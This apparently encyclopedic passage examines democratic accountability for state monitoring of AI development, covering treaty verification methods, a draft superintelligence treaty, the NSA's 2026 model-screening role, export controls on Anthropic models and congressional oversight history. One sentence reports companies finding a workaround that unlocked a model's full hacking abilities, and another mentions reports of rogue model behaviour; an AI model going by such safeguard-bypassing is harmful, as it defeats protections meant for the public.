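# Democratic accountability for state monitoring of AI development

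## Why intelligence agencies would monitor AI development

State monitoring of AI development means government efforts to learn who is building advanced AI, with what equipment, and within what limits. Some of it is open, as when a company files a report or an inspector visits a building. Much of the rest could fall to intelligence agencies, which collect and analyse information in secret. Democratic accountability requires these agencies to answer for their monitoring to legislatures, courts and, ultimately, voters. No treaty limits AI development today, though researchers have drafted several. In a narrower, domestic case, the US National Security Agency (NSA), best known for intercepting foreign communications, has helped screen new AI models since June 2026.

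### What a limit would restrict

Developers train an AI model by running a program on large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure the computing power this takes, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Most proposals therefore start by capping the number of chips anyone may hold outside monitored sites, or the compute used in a single training run.

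*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds research to the list, because better algorithms and data also improve models, so progress would continue under a cap on compute alone. Other rules concern release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much each frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached) could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) outlines a milder US–Chinese deal that would not limit development. Either side could carry out training runs above a set size if it declared them beforehand and accepted monitoring.

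The evidence of a breach depends on the rule. For a rule on chips, the evidence is physical, such as serial numbers, sales records, or a building with too much cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise tracking chips more than data centres, since few companies make the chips, while covert data centres may be hard to find and several small ones can share a training run. Chips training the same model must also exchange a lot of data. The *Summary* of that report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants a halt to the race for superintelligence, lists bandwidth and power draw among the signs of training that an outsider could measure. For a rule on release, inspectors would have to test the model itself, and tests still lag behind what models can do.

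Research is the hardest part of AI development to detect. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The evidence of research is in notebooks, code, messages and people's heads, so a government that wants to obtain it without asking has to spy on people.

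### Ten ways to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, and sorts them by how much cooperation each needs. National technical means need none from the suspected state, access-dependent methods need its permission to enter, and hardware-dependent methods need rules that bind chip makers. The methods are not sorted by secrecy, and national technical means include both secret and open ones.

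| Group | Method | What it could reveal | Does it rest on secret collection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Heat, cooling plant, construction | Partly: spy satellites, but also commercial images |
| | Whistleblowers | Insiders' knowledge of hidden sites | No, though reports stay confidential |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large cluster | Yes, when a state steals another's grid data |
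| | Customs data analysis | Unexplained imports of chips | Mostly no: a state can read its own trade records |
| | Financial intelligence | Large or odd payments for hardware | Partly: confidential reports from banks |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Chip identifiers, activity logs, tampering | No |
| | Chip factory inspections | Number and type of chips | No |
| | Developer inspections | Code, training records, staff concerns | No |
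| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | No |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, flagged by the chip's own software | No |

Seven of the ten could in principle run on openly declared rules. But while inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, they need someone else to find undeclared ones, which is the main reason intelligence agencies get involved. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, six use satellites, four use human intelligence or interviews, and two use intercepted signals or cyber operations.

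Koopmanschap and Barten also worked out how far physical detection goes. A site with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s draws some 10 megawatts and needs cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size, so a satellite will usually find it. At 1,000 the chillers resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100 the whole thing fits in a 12-metre container. Records help with the rest, up to a point: of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that something like a million would stay unaccounted for after a harder search. Against someone who is deliberately hiding, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. (The 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research.)

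Below that size, agencies would look for money and people rather than buildings. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that illicitly training a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B across scattered sites would cost roughly $441 million, a sum that agencies have a fair chance of noticing through financial and procurement intelligence. For research bans, Scher lists 28 mechanisms and judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most likely to expose a covert project. Intelligence gathering includes intercepted communications, payment records, and interviews with researchers and people close to them.

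Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as one of six layers of verification. They note that states have long experience of it and can do it alone, but that it is adversarial, its effectiveness is unclear, and third parties have difficulty verifying what an agency reports. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special hardware there. Such methods could reduce the need for intelligence, but hardware in declared data centres will not find hidden ones.

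### The draft agreement

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far better than people at every mental task until someone can do so safely, though they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their draft would cap training runs, restrict some research and move all but small groups of chips into monitored facilities.

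The states that join form a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries are the first members of its Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, so each has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body works under the council, which appoints its Director-General and can recall them. The technical body keeps registers of chips, coordinates inspections and has a division that receives information the parties gather.

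Article X of the draft agreement, which covers information, leaves spying to the parties, who monitor one another with their own capabilities, including intelligence services. Each party promises not to interfere with or hide things from the others' national technical means, which the draft defines to include satellites, signals and cyber capabilities. The United States and China each operate a separate verification effort in addition to their existing intelligence services, and the technical body must give both of them everything it receives, unfiltered. The article also protects whistleblowers and provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. These inspections need the council's consensus, after which the host must open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 a year.

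Scher and colleagues argue against creating an international spy service because no treaty body has ever been required to build a self-sufficient intelligence capability as strong as states would need. They also think such a service is unnecessary. Superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, so each already has good reason to watch anyone able to build it. Parallel national efforts let the parties keep most of their autonomy and don't interfere with existing intelligence work, and the United States and China would insist on their own analysis in any case.

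This is a convincing account of how rivals behave, but it is weaker on two other points. A government that has reason to watch its rivals may not have reason to share what it learns, and Article X does not oblige a party to pass on its intelligence, although another article requires it to report any oversized training run it discovers. A government also lacks the same reason to scrutinize itself, or a company whose work it wants. A second text, the *Article X* on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not change this. It lets a majority of the council order an inspection and omits the paragraph on separate American and Chinese efforts, but the parties' own information gathering is still a key source.

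Arms control offers precedents for using intelligence agencies to monitor AI development. Nuclear inspectors looking for secret facilities receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Treaty clauses that prohibit interference with satellites date from the Cold War. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) found ten such clauses in a database of 33 treaties, all in agreements between two states, and conclude that a multilateral AI treaty with one would be novel. However, Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is multilateral, so such a clause may be less novel than the database suggests.

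### From collection to enforcement

Monitoring leads to consequences in four steps: collection, analysis, finding and enforcement. People can be wronged at each step, though not always the same people.

Collecting intelligence on AI development exposes the people and companies that hold the evidence. Developers risk losing trade secrets, and chip owners must disclose what chips they have and where. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an agency to follow many of them individually. The draft treaty contemplates tracking the employment of people whose former field it has restricted, even if they have done nothing wrong.

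Officials combine fragments of information to reach a judgement, and they can mistake a harmless site for a suspicious one. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, draws heavy, steady power day and night, much as a data centre does, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 such mines in the United States alone. Foreign states worry about what they might disclose to rivals. Daley explains that data a country hands over to prove compliance, such as patterns of chip outages, can also reveal to a rival how reliable its computing base is, and that later analytical tools may extract more from stored data.

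A finding is an authoritative decision that someone broke the rules. In the draft, the Executive Council makes this decision after the accused state has had 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Because the council acts by consensus, a finding against the United States or China would apparently need the accused country's own vote. Smaller states have no vote, and companies and researchers have no role in the procedure.

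Enforcement begins with extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. Scher thinks prison is plausible for individuals. Article XII of the draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, and it lets a single state act on "credible evidence" and face the council's review afterwards. One government could therefore collect and analyse the intelligence, decide that a breach has occurred and enforce the agreement before anyone else has checked the evidence. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but the draft does not require it to publish the evidence. A mistaken attack would harm people near the target, and the public everywhere is at risk if an agency misses a real breach or keeps it to itself.

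### Why secrecy weakens accountability

Accountability is the duty to explain one's actions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. If the explanation is missing or false, that body has no basis for judgment, and secrecy makes it easy to withhold an explanation or give a false one.

A legislative committee that wants to know whether an agency has read AI researchers' private messages must usually ask the agency itself, which knows what files exist and has a say in which ones the committee sees. Cooperation between states can make oversight harder still. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's research monitors borrow the rule of originator control, which bars recipients of shared intelligence from disclosing it without the supplying agency's permission. They note that the rule may apply even to oversight bodies.

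Courts wait for someone to sue, but a chip owner will normally never learn that an agency has searched their bank records. An owner who only suspects a search may be unable to show a court any harm.

Voters are in an even worse position. Whether verification is good enough is partly a political judgement. Daley gives the example of the test ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Those numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than any finding from seismology. Citizens can debate such a choice if they know roughly what the monitors can detect, but for AI they don't. Koopmanschap and Barten found it hard to estimate from public information how small a hidden cluster the agencies could find. Agencies have a good reason to keep this secret, since a cheat who knows a satellite's limits can build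 something it won't detect. But the same secrecy would also hide the failure of an agency that had found nothing because it had barely looked.

### Foreigners and citizens

A government usually cannot order a foreign company to hand over its records, so it relies on satellites, intercepts and informants. The people it watches abroad have no vote in its elections and few rights in its courts. At home it can use the law, and Scher and colleagues list compulsory reporting of chip clusters, sales records, interviews with technicians, and police investigation where officials suspect concealment. Scher and Thiergart expect many treaty mechanisms to work for domestic regulation too, though MIRI adds that some would be more than a regulator needs, since a domestic company is more likely than a rival state to obey the law.

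The case for lighter tools at home is stronger than that. A government that can track AI researchers can track the critics among them, and Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research and surveillance overreach as risks of his own mechanisms. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian could misuse features of their treaty. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence, and that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. They may be right, but their comparison of the two dangers leaves out who would control the monitors, and they give only one sentence to safeguards for domestic powers (multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency).

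AI also blurs the line between foreign and domestic targets. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, the two countries with the largest role in the draft treaty, so many of the obvious subjects for their governments to monitor are their own companies and citizens. Under the draft, intelligence agencies and domestic police would work together to locate chips. The technical body must also pass everything to both governments, so a declaration that an American company files under American law would reach China's verification effort, and a Chinese company's declaration would reach the American one. Any limits Congress places on the NSA's use of the American company's data would not bind the Chinese government.

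## How the US National Security Agency came to screen AI models

The United States already monitors some domestic AI development, and until June 2026 it did so through a civilian office. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had tested models since 2024 under published agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, as Tillipman recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026).

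In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Anthropic held the model back and gave a preview to about 150 organisations that work on cyber defence. The White House drafted an order that would have given the government access to such models for 90 days before release. President Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a version that reduced the period to 30 days.

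### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. The NSA's director then decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, has a consulting role in building the benchmark but none in deciding which models qualify.

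The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the definition, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days run before release to those partners. Many press reports wrongly assumed that they run before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the early access may last. If the developer agreed, a model could stay restricted to trusted partners indefinitely.

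Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves every department's existing legal powers, so another department could still block a model under another law. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

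| Step | Who decides | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting others | No |
| Designating a model as covered | NSA director | No |
| Sharing the assessment with the developer | Government, "as appropriate" | A developer cannot insist on seeing it |
| Asking for a determination during development | Developer | Yes |
| Giving the government up to 30 days' access | Developer | Yes |
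| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | Yes, by staying out of the framework |

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, described the difference in a post that Breaking Defense quoted: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Tillipman reads the text the same way, since nothing in it makes the director's decision depend on a developer's request. In practice, though, the NSA would probably have to wait for a release or judge the model from indirect evidence if the developer didn't cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

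Refusing may also cost a developer government business. Tillipman, who studies government contracts, argues that federal purchasing can in effect make the process compulsory, although the order says it is not. An agency buying AI can give a higher score to bidders whose models have been through the process, and later make participation a condition of bidding. Contractors can then demand the same from their own suppliers, including AI companies that never sign a federal contract. She cites the government's security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and only then became law. Her argument about AI is a forecast, but the largest developers already sell to the government and want to sell more.

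The order gives no outside body a role in any of these steps. Members of Congress's intelligence committees can ask to see a classified benchmark, and the NSA's inspector general can audit how staff use it, but the order does not require officials to notify either of them. A developer could still sue under some other law. Tillipman notes that ordinary challenges to a federal contract award may cover the contract's published terms but not the secret test behind them. The president can rewrite the order at will, and Congress can override it by statute.

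### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the signing, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use). The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it took both models offline for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

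The administration and Anthropic disagree about the grounds for the export controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. It says the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Commerce gave no specifics in its letter, so an outsider could not use it to judge between the two accounts. Neither account mentions the NSA.

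The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls assume that something crosses a border, but a model like Fable stays on American servers while customers abroad send it questions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to treat access to the model's abilities as an export, even when both the model and the foreign user are in the United States. Whether existing law clearly supports that reading is disputed. A court could have settled the question, but Anthropic complied and negotiated.

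The Commerce Department lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, Fox Business reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to the models returned on 1 July.

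In return, Anthropic made three commitments, which Lutnick listed in a letter seen by Reuters and described by Sobhan in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The company would look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, which the June order had made voluntary. Bove adds, citing Politico, that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the government turned to compulsion after its requests failed, and other developers will have noticed.

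Only the department that imposed the controls reviewed them. Foreign customers also lost the service but had no standing in the talks. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

### The release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability, and denied that the administration was taking a more heavy-handed approach in general. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an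 American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI confirmed the main point on the record in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026). It announced a limited preview, at the government's request, for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending against hackers.

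The wider release followed on 9 July. Few details of the intervening period are known. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), again relying on one unnamed source, reports that CAISI rather than the NSA did the testing, and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, as Smillie reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026), but he did not say what they were.

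OpenAI and the White House disagree on whether the government gave permission for the release. OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. The official was right about the law. But OpenAI had planned an open launch, held it back for 13 days at the government's request, and changed the product before releasing it.

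The informality also limits outside review of the decision. A request has no legal force, so a court has no order to examine. The executive branch and OpenAI did not have to tell anyone else what the testers found, which changes they wanted, or why the revised model was acceptable. Only OpenAI could have reversed the outcome, by releasing the model anyway, but two weeks earlier it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

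### The unpublished framework and the task force

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month and declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. CAISI had reportedly been ordered in June to stop publishing its assessments. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc".

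Several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework. It was still not public on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a developer that joins may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Congress is the obvious outside body to review the framework, but a letter from individual senators does not oblige anyone to hand it over.

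On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate the government's wider work on AI. Clayton's regular job includes oversight of the NSA. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies, but none of the named members comes from outside the government.

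The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes the task force's focus as using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. It had published no report by 6 December, but its deadline is not until February 2027.

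### The encryption episode

The NSA itself came into public view on 2 December, after AI models had started to make progress on the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and most other internet traffic. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, give the public sequence:

- On Monday 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical.
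- On Wednesday 2 December the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster, starting at once, because of what AI companies had told it in private. Eight technology companies backed the appeal. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office denied any "immediate and widespread threat".
- On Saturday 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. They saw no immediate danger and no effect on the newer standards. They also disclosed that they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

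On 3 December the New York Times reported that in recent weeks the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the newspaper cited people familiar with the matter. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

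Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei published the other, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, on 6 December. VandeHei (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of much faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

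His more general allegation matters most for accountability. He writes that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

The sourcing is thin. VandeHei says he picked up the account during a week in Washington and San Francisco. He quotes nobody on the NSA's role and does not say how many people he spoke to, or whether they worked for the government or the companies. He names none of the rejected models and gives no dates, so his "several" may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were already public. He attributes the rejections to the administration and only the slowing to the NSA. The request for a pause has better support because two outlets reported it, though they may have relied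 on the same people. They also differ on who made the request and how many companies received it. The companies' statement confirms close consultation over disclosure, but not a pause.

A pause could well have been sensible, because publishing a weakness before banks and governments have replaced the affected encryption would help attackers first. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and research that has to go through its staff gives it an early look at weaknesses it might want to use. Outside cryptographers could examine the attack that Anthropic made public and explain why it was impractical, but they can't do the same for unpublished findings. Congress's intelligence committees could question the NSA about its request, but nothing on the public record shows that they knew of it beforehand, or that anyone outside the executive branch approved it.

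### Expertise and licensing

The case for giving the NSA this work rests on its expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its Fort Meade, Maryland, headquarters, and some of their best tools have long been highly classified. Even Tillipman, who thinks the designation belongs elsewhere, accepts that advanced hacking is the NSA's field and that information about the threats is secret. She also defends confidential tests, because developers would tune their models to any published set of attacks.

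"Only" is an overstatement, because CAISI had tested frontier models for two years and tested GPT-5.6, the one model whose clearance has any publicly known details. Tillipman concedes that CAISI lacks resources and a statutory basis. The NSA has a stronger claim to judge how dangerous a hacking ability is, given what foreign agencies can already do, than to decide what to do about it. The order at least separates these two tasks on paper, since the director's designation does not itself stop a release.

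Critics answer that the separation no longer holds in practice and that the result is a licensing system Congress never enacted. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does, because the administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public may have it. He gives hypothetical but plausible examples of abuse, in which officials secretly give one party's campaign early access to a new model, or hold up one company's release while letting a competitor's through. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, reaches much the same conclusion and calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

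The administration's defenders reply that companies remain free to release new models. When Trump signed the order, White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that the shorter window would let companies comply without delaying them, according to Breaking Defense. GPT-5.6 was nonetheless delayed within a month of the signing.

The critics' label of de facto licensing fits OpenAI's case, because the company waited for an approval that no law required. Anthropic's case was closer to actual licensing, because a legal order required a licence for foreign access, though the authority for the order was contested. Both cases occurred in the summer, before the framework existed. The evidence on whether screening has since become routine for every frontier model consists largely of VandeHei's account and a document that the public cannot read.

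An administration might prefer requests to rules because a voluntary scheme avoids a court test of the president's authority. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory permit without relying on a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A voluntary scheme also suits large developers better than it suits their smaller competitors, because large developers have access to officials and can help write the terms.

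Some critics instead object that the order leaves review voluntary. Another article in Just Security calls the classified benchmark worthwhile but warns that a reckless developer can stay out. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) likewise says the benchmark could be the basis for a workable mandatory system.

These critics partly agree with the first group. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants that power to come with disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Anthropic objected to the June directive, but in the same statement supported letting the government block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. So the main dispute is over who sets the grounds for stopping a model and who can check that officials kept to them.

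Tillipman would divide the work. CAISI would publish the standard and testing method, accredited outside firms would run the tests under secure conditions, and the NSA would supply secret threat information in a confidential annex. Developers, Congress and courts could then understand what a designation means without seeing the attacks used to reach it. The order leaves room for this because it requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, not the framework.

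## Oversight by legislatures

Congress could replace Executive Order 14409 with a statute, but its members would first have to learn what the NSA does under the order. Legislatures have difficulty finding out what all the secret agencies they fund are doing. Three American investigations and the record of a British committee show what legislatures have learned about such agencies and how late they learned it.

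### The tools and their limits

| Tool | What a legislature can do with it | How secrecy weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Cut an agency's money or attach conditions to it | Most members vote on sums they have not examined |
| Hearings | Question officials under oath | A closed session gives voters nothing to judge |
| Subpoena | Demand documents and testimony | A committee must already know what to ask for, and the majority party normally controls the power |
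| Required notification | Make an agency report without being asked | The executive decides what counts and may restrict who hears it |
| Statute | Grant, limit or end a power | Members who know of a problem can't explain it to the colleagues whose votes they need |

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) illustrates the first row. The administration's request for $81.9 billion for national intelligence is public, but the details are in a secret schedule that has the legal status of public law. The committee considered it impractical to publish even an estimate of the bill's cost. Under the committee's rules, any senator may read the schedule.

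Federal law requires the agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. For covert action abroad, the president may limit notice to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two committees. The law does not clearly cover the screening of AI models. An administration could argue that testing an American product with its maker's consent is not an intelligence activity, and the June order does not require separate notice.

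Legislators can do little with what they learn in a classified briefing. They usually cannot take notes away, bring a trusted expert or repeat what they heard. A senator who learned the NSA's threshold for a dangerous model could not ask an outside cryptographer whether it made sense.

Congress has more leverage when an agency needs something from it. In June 2026 an important surveillance power expired because senators were deadlocked over the president's choice of acting intelligence chief, according to CBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says he hopes Senate can confirm Trump's DNI pick*. The NSA's screening role has no expiry date, so Congress has no such opportunity to bargain over it.

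### The Church Committee

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a temporary investigating committee, chaired by Frank Church of Idaho. Over some 15 months the committee and a staff of about 150 interviewed roughly 800 people and reviewed about 110,000 documents.

Much of what they found concerned COINTELPRO, a set of FBI operations from 1956 to 1971 that aimed to disrupt domestic political groups. The FBI first targeted the Communist Party, then civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan and the anti-war movement. Agents forged letters to break up friendships and marriages, and tried to get people fired. Headquarters approved more than 2,000 such actions. In a related campaign, the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. secret recordings of his private life, with an anonymous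 letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

SHAMROCK, the other main discovery, is a closer parallel to AI screening. From 1945 three telegraph companies let the NSA's military predecessor, and later the NSA, copy much of their international traffic without warrants. By the 1970s analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read. The companies had asked for assurances that the government would not prosecute them, and then stayed quiet for 30 years. The NSA ended the programme in May 1975, while investigators were already asking questions, and Church made it public that November over the Ford administration's objections.

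Nobody involved in SHAMROCK had a reason to tell Congress about it. The NSA got the telegrams it wanted, the telegraph companies avoided trouble, and their customers knew nothing. AI screening also relies on private cooperation between the NSA and a few companies, but a developer has a motive to complain if officials delay its model. Its users, like the telegraph customers, wouldn't know if the NSA obtained their conversations while testing a model unless somebody told them. A committee can't rely on complaints to protect these users, so it needs a record of all the data the agency receives.

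The Church Committee's investigation led to a permanent Senate intelligence committee in 1976, a House one in 1977 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. It had advantages that later investigations have rarely had. Watergate had just discredited the executive branch, and Church's staff worked from original files instead of summaries. A parallel House investigation under Otis Pike was less successful. The House voted 246 to 124 to withhold its report until the president had cleared it, and the public read it only because someone leaked a copy.

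Even the Church Committee left much unpublished. Its archives became eligible for public release only in October 2026, half a century later, and then only after a declassification review, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

### Briefings for a few members after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some communications of people in the United States without the warrants that the 1978 act required. Officials at first told only the senior members of the two intelligence committees, and later told a few party leaders. Five inspectors general counted 17 briefings held before the New York Times disclosed the programme in December 2005.

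Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, attended a briefing on the programme in July 2003. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, by hand because he could not ask anyone to type the letter. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, without staff or lawyers to consult, he could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He put a sealed copy in the committee's safe as proof that he had objected. He could do little else, because telling the full committee would have broken the conditions of the briefing.

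The administration nevertheless used the briefings to deflect political criticism. After the disclosure, Bush pointed out that he had informed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. His attorney general later testified that a group of leaders had agreed in March 2004 that the programme should continue. Several of those present denied this, and there were no agreed minutes to settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members on law and policy, doubted that notifying so few members was lawful, because the eight-person rule covers covert action and the programme was intelligence collection.

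Once the programme was public, Congress debated it and by 2008 had legalised much of it, with protection from lawsuits for the telephone companies that had helped. The members who heard the early briefings might therefore well have approved something similar if they had been free to discuss it, but the secrecy prevented them from setting any limits for the first four years.

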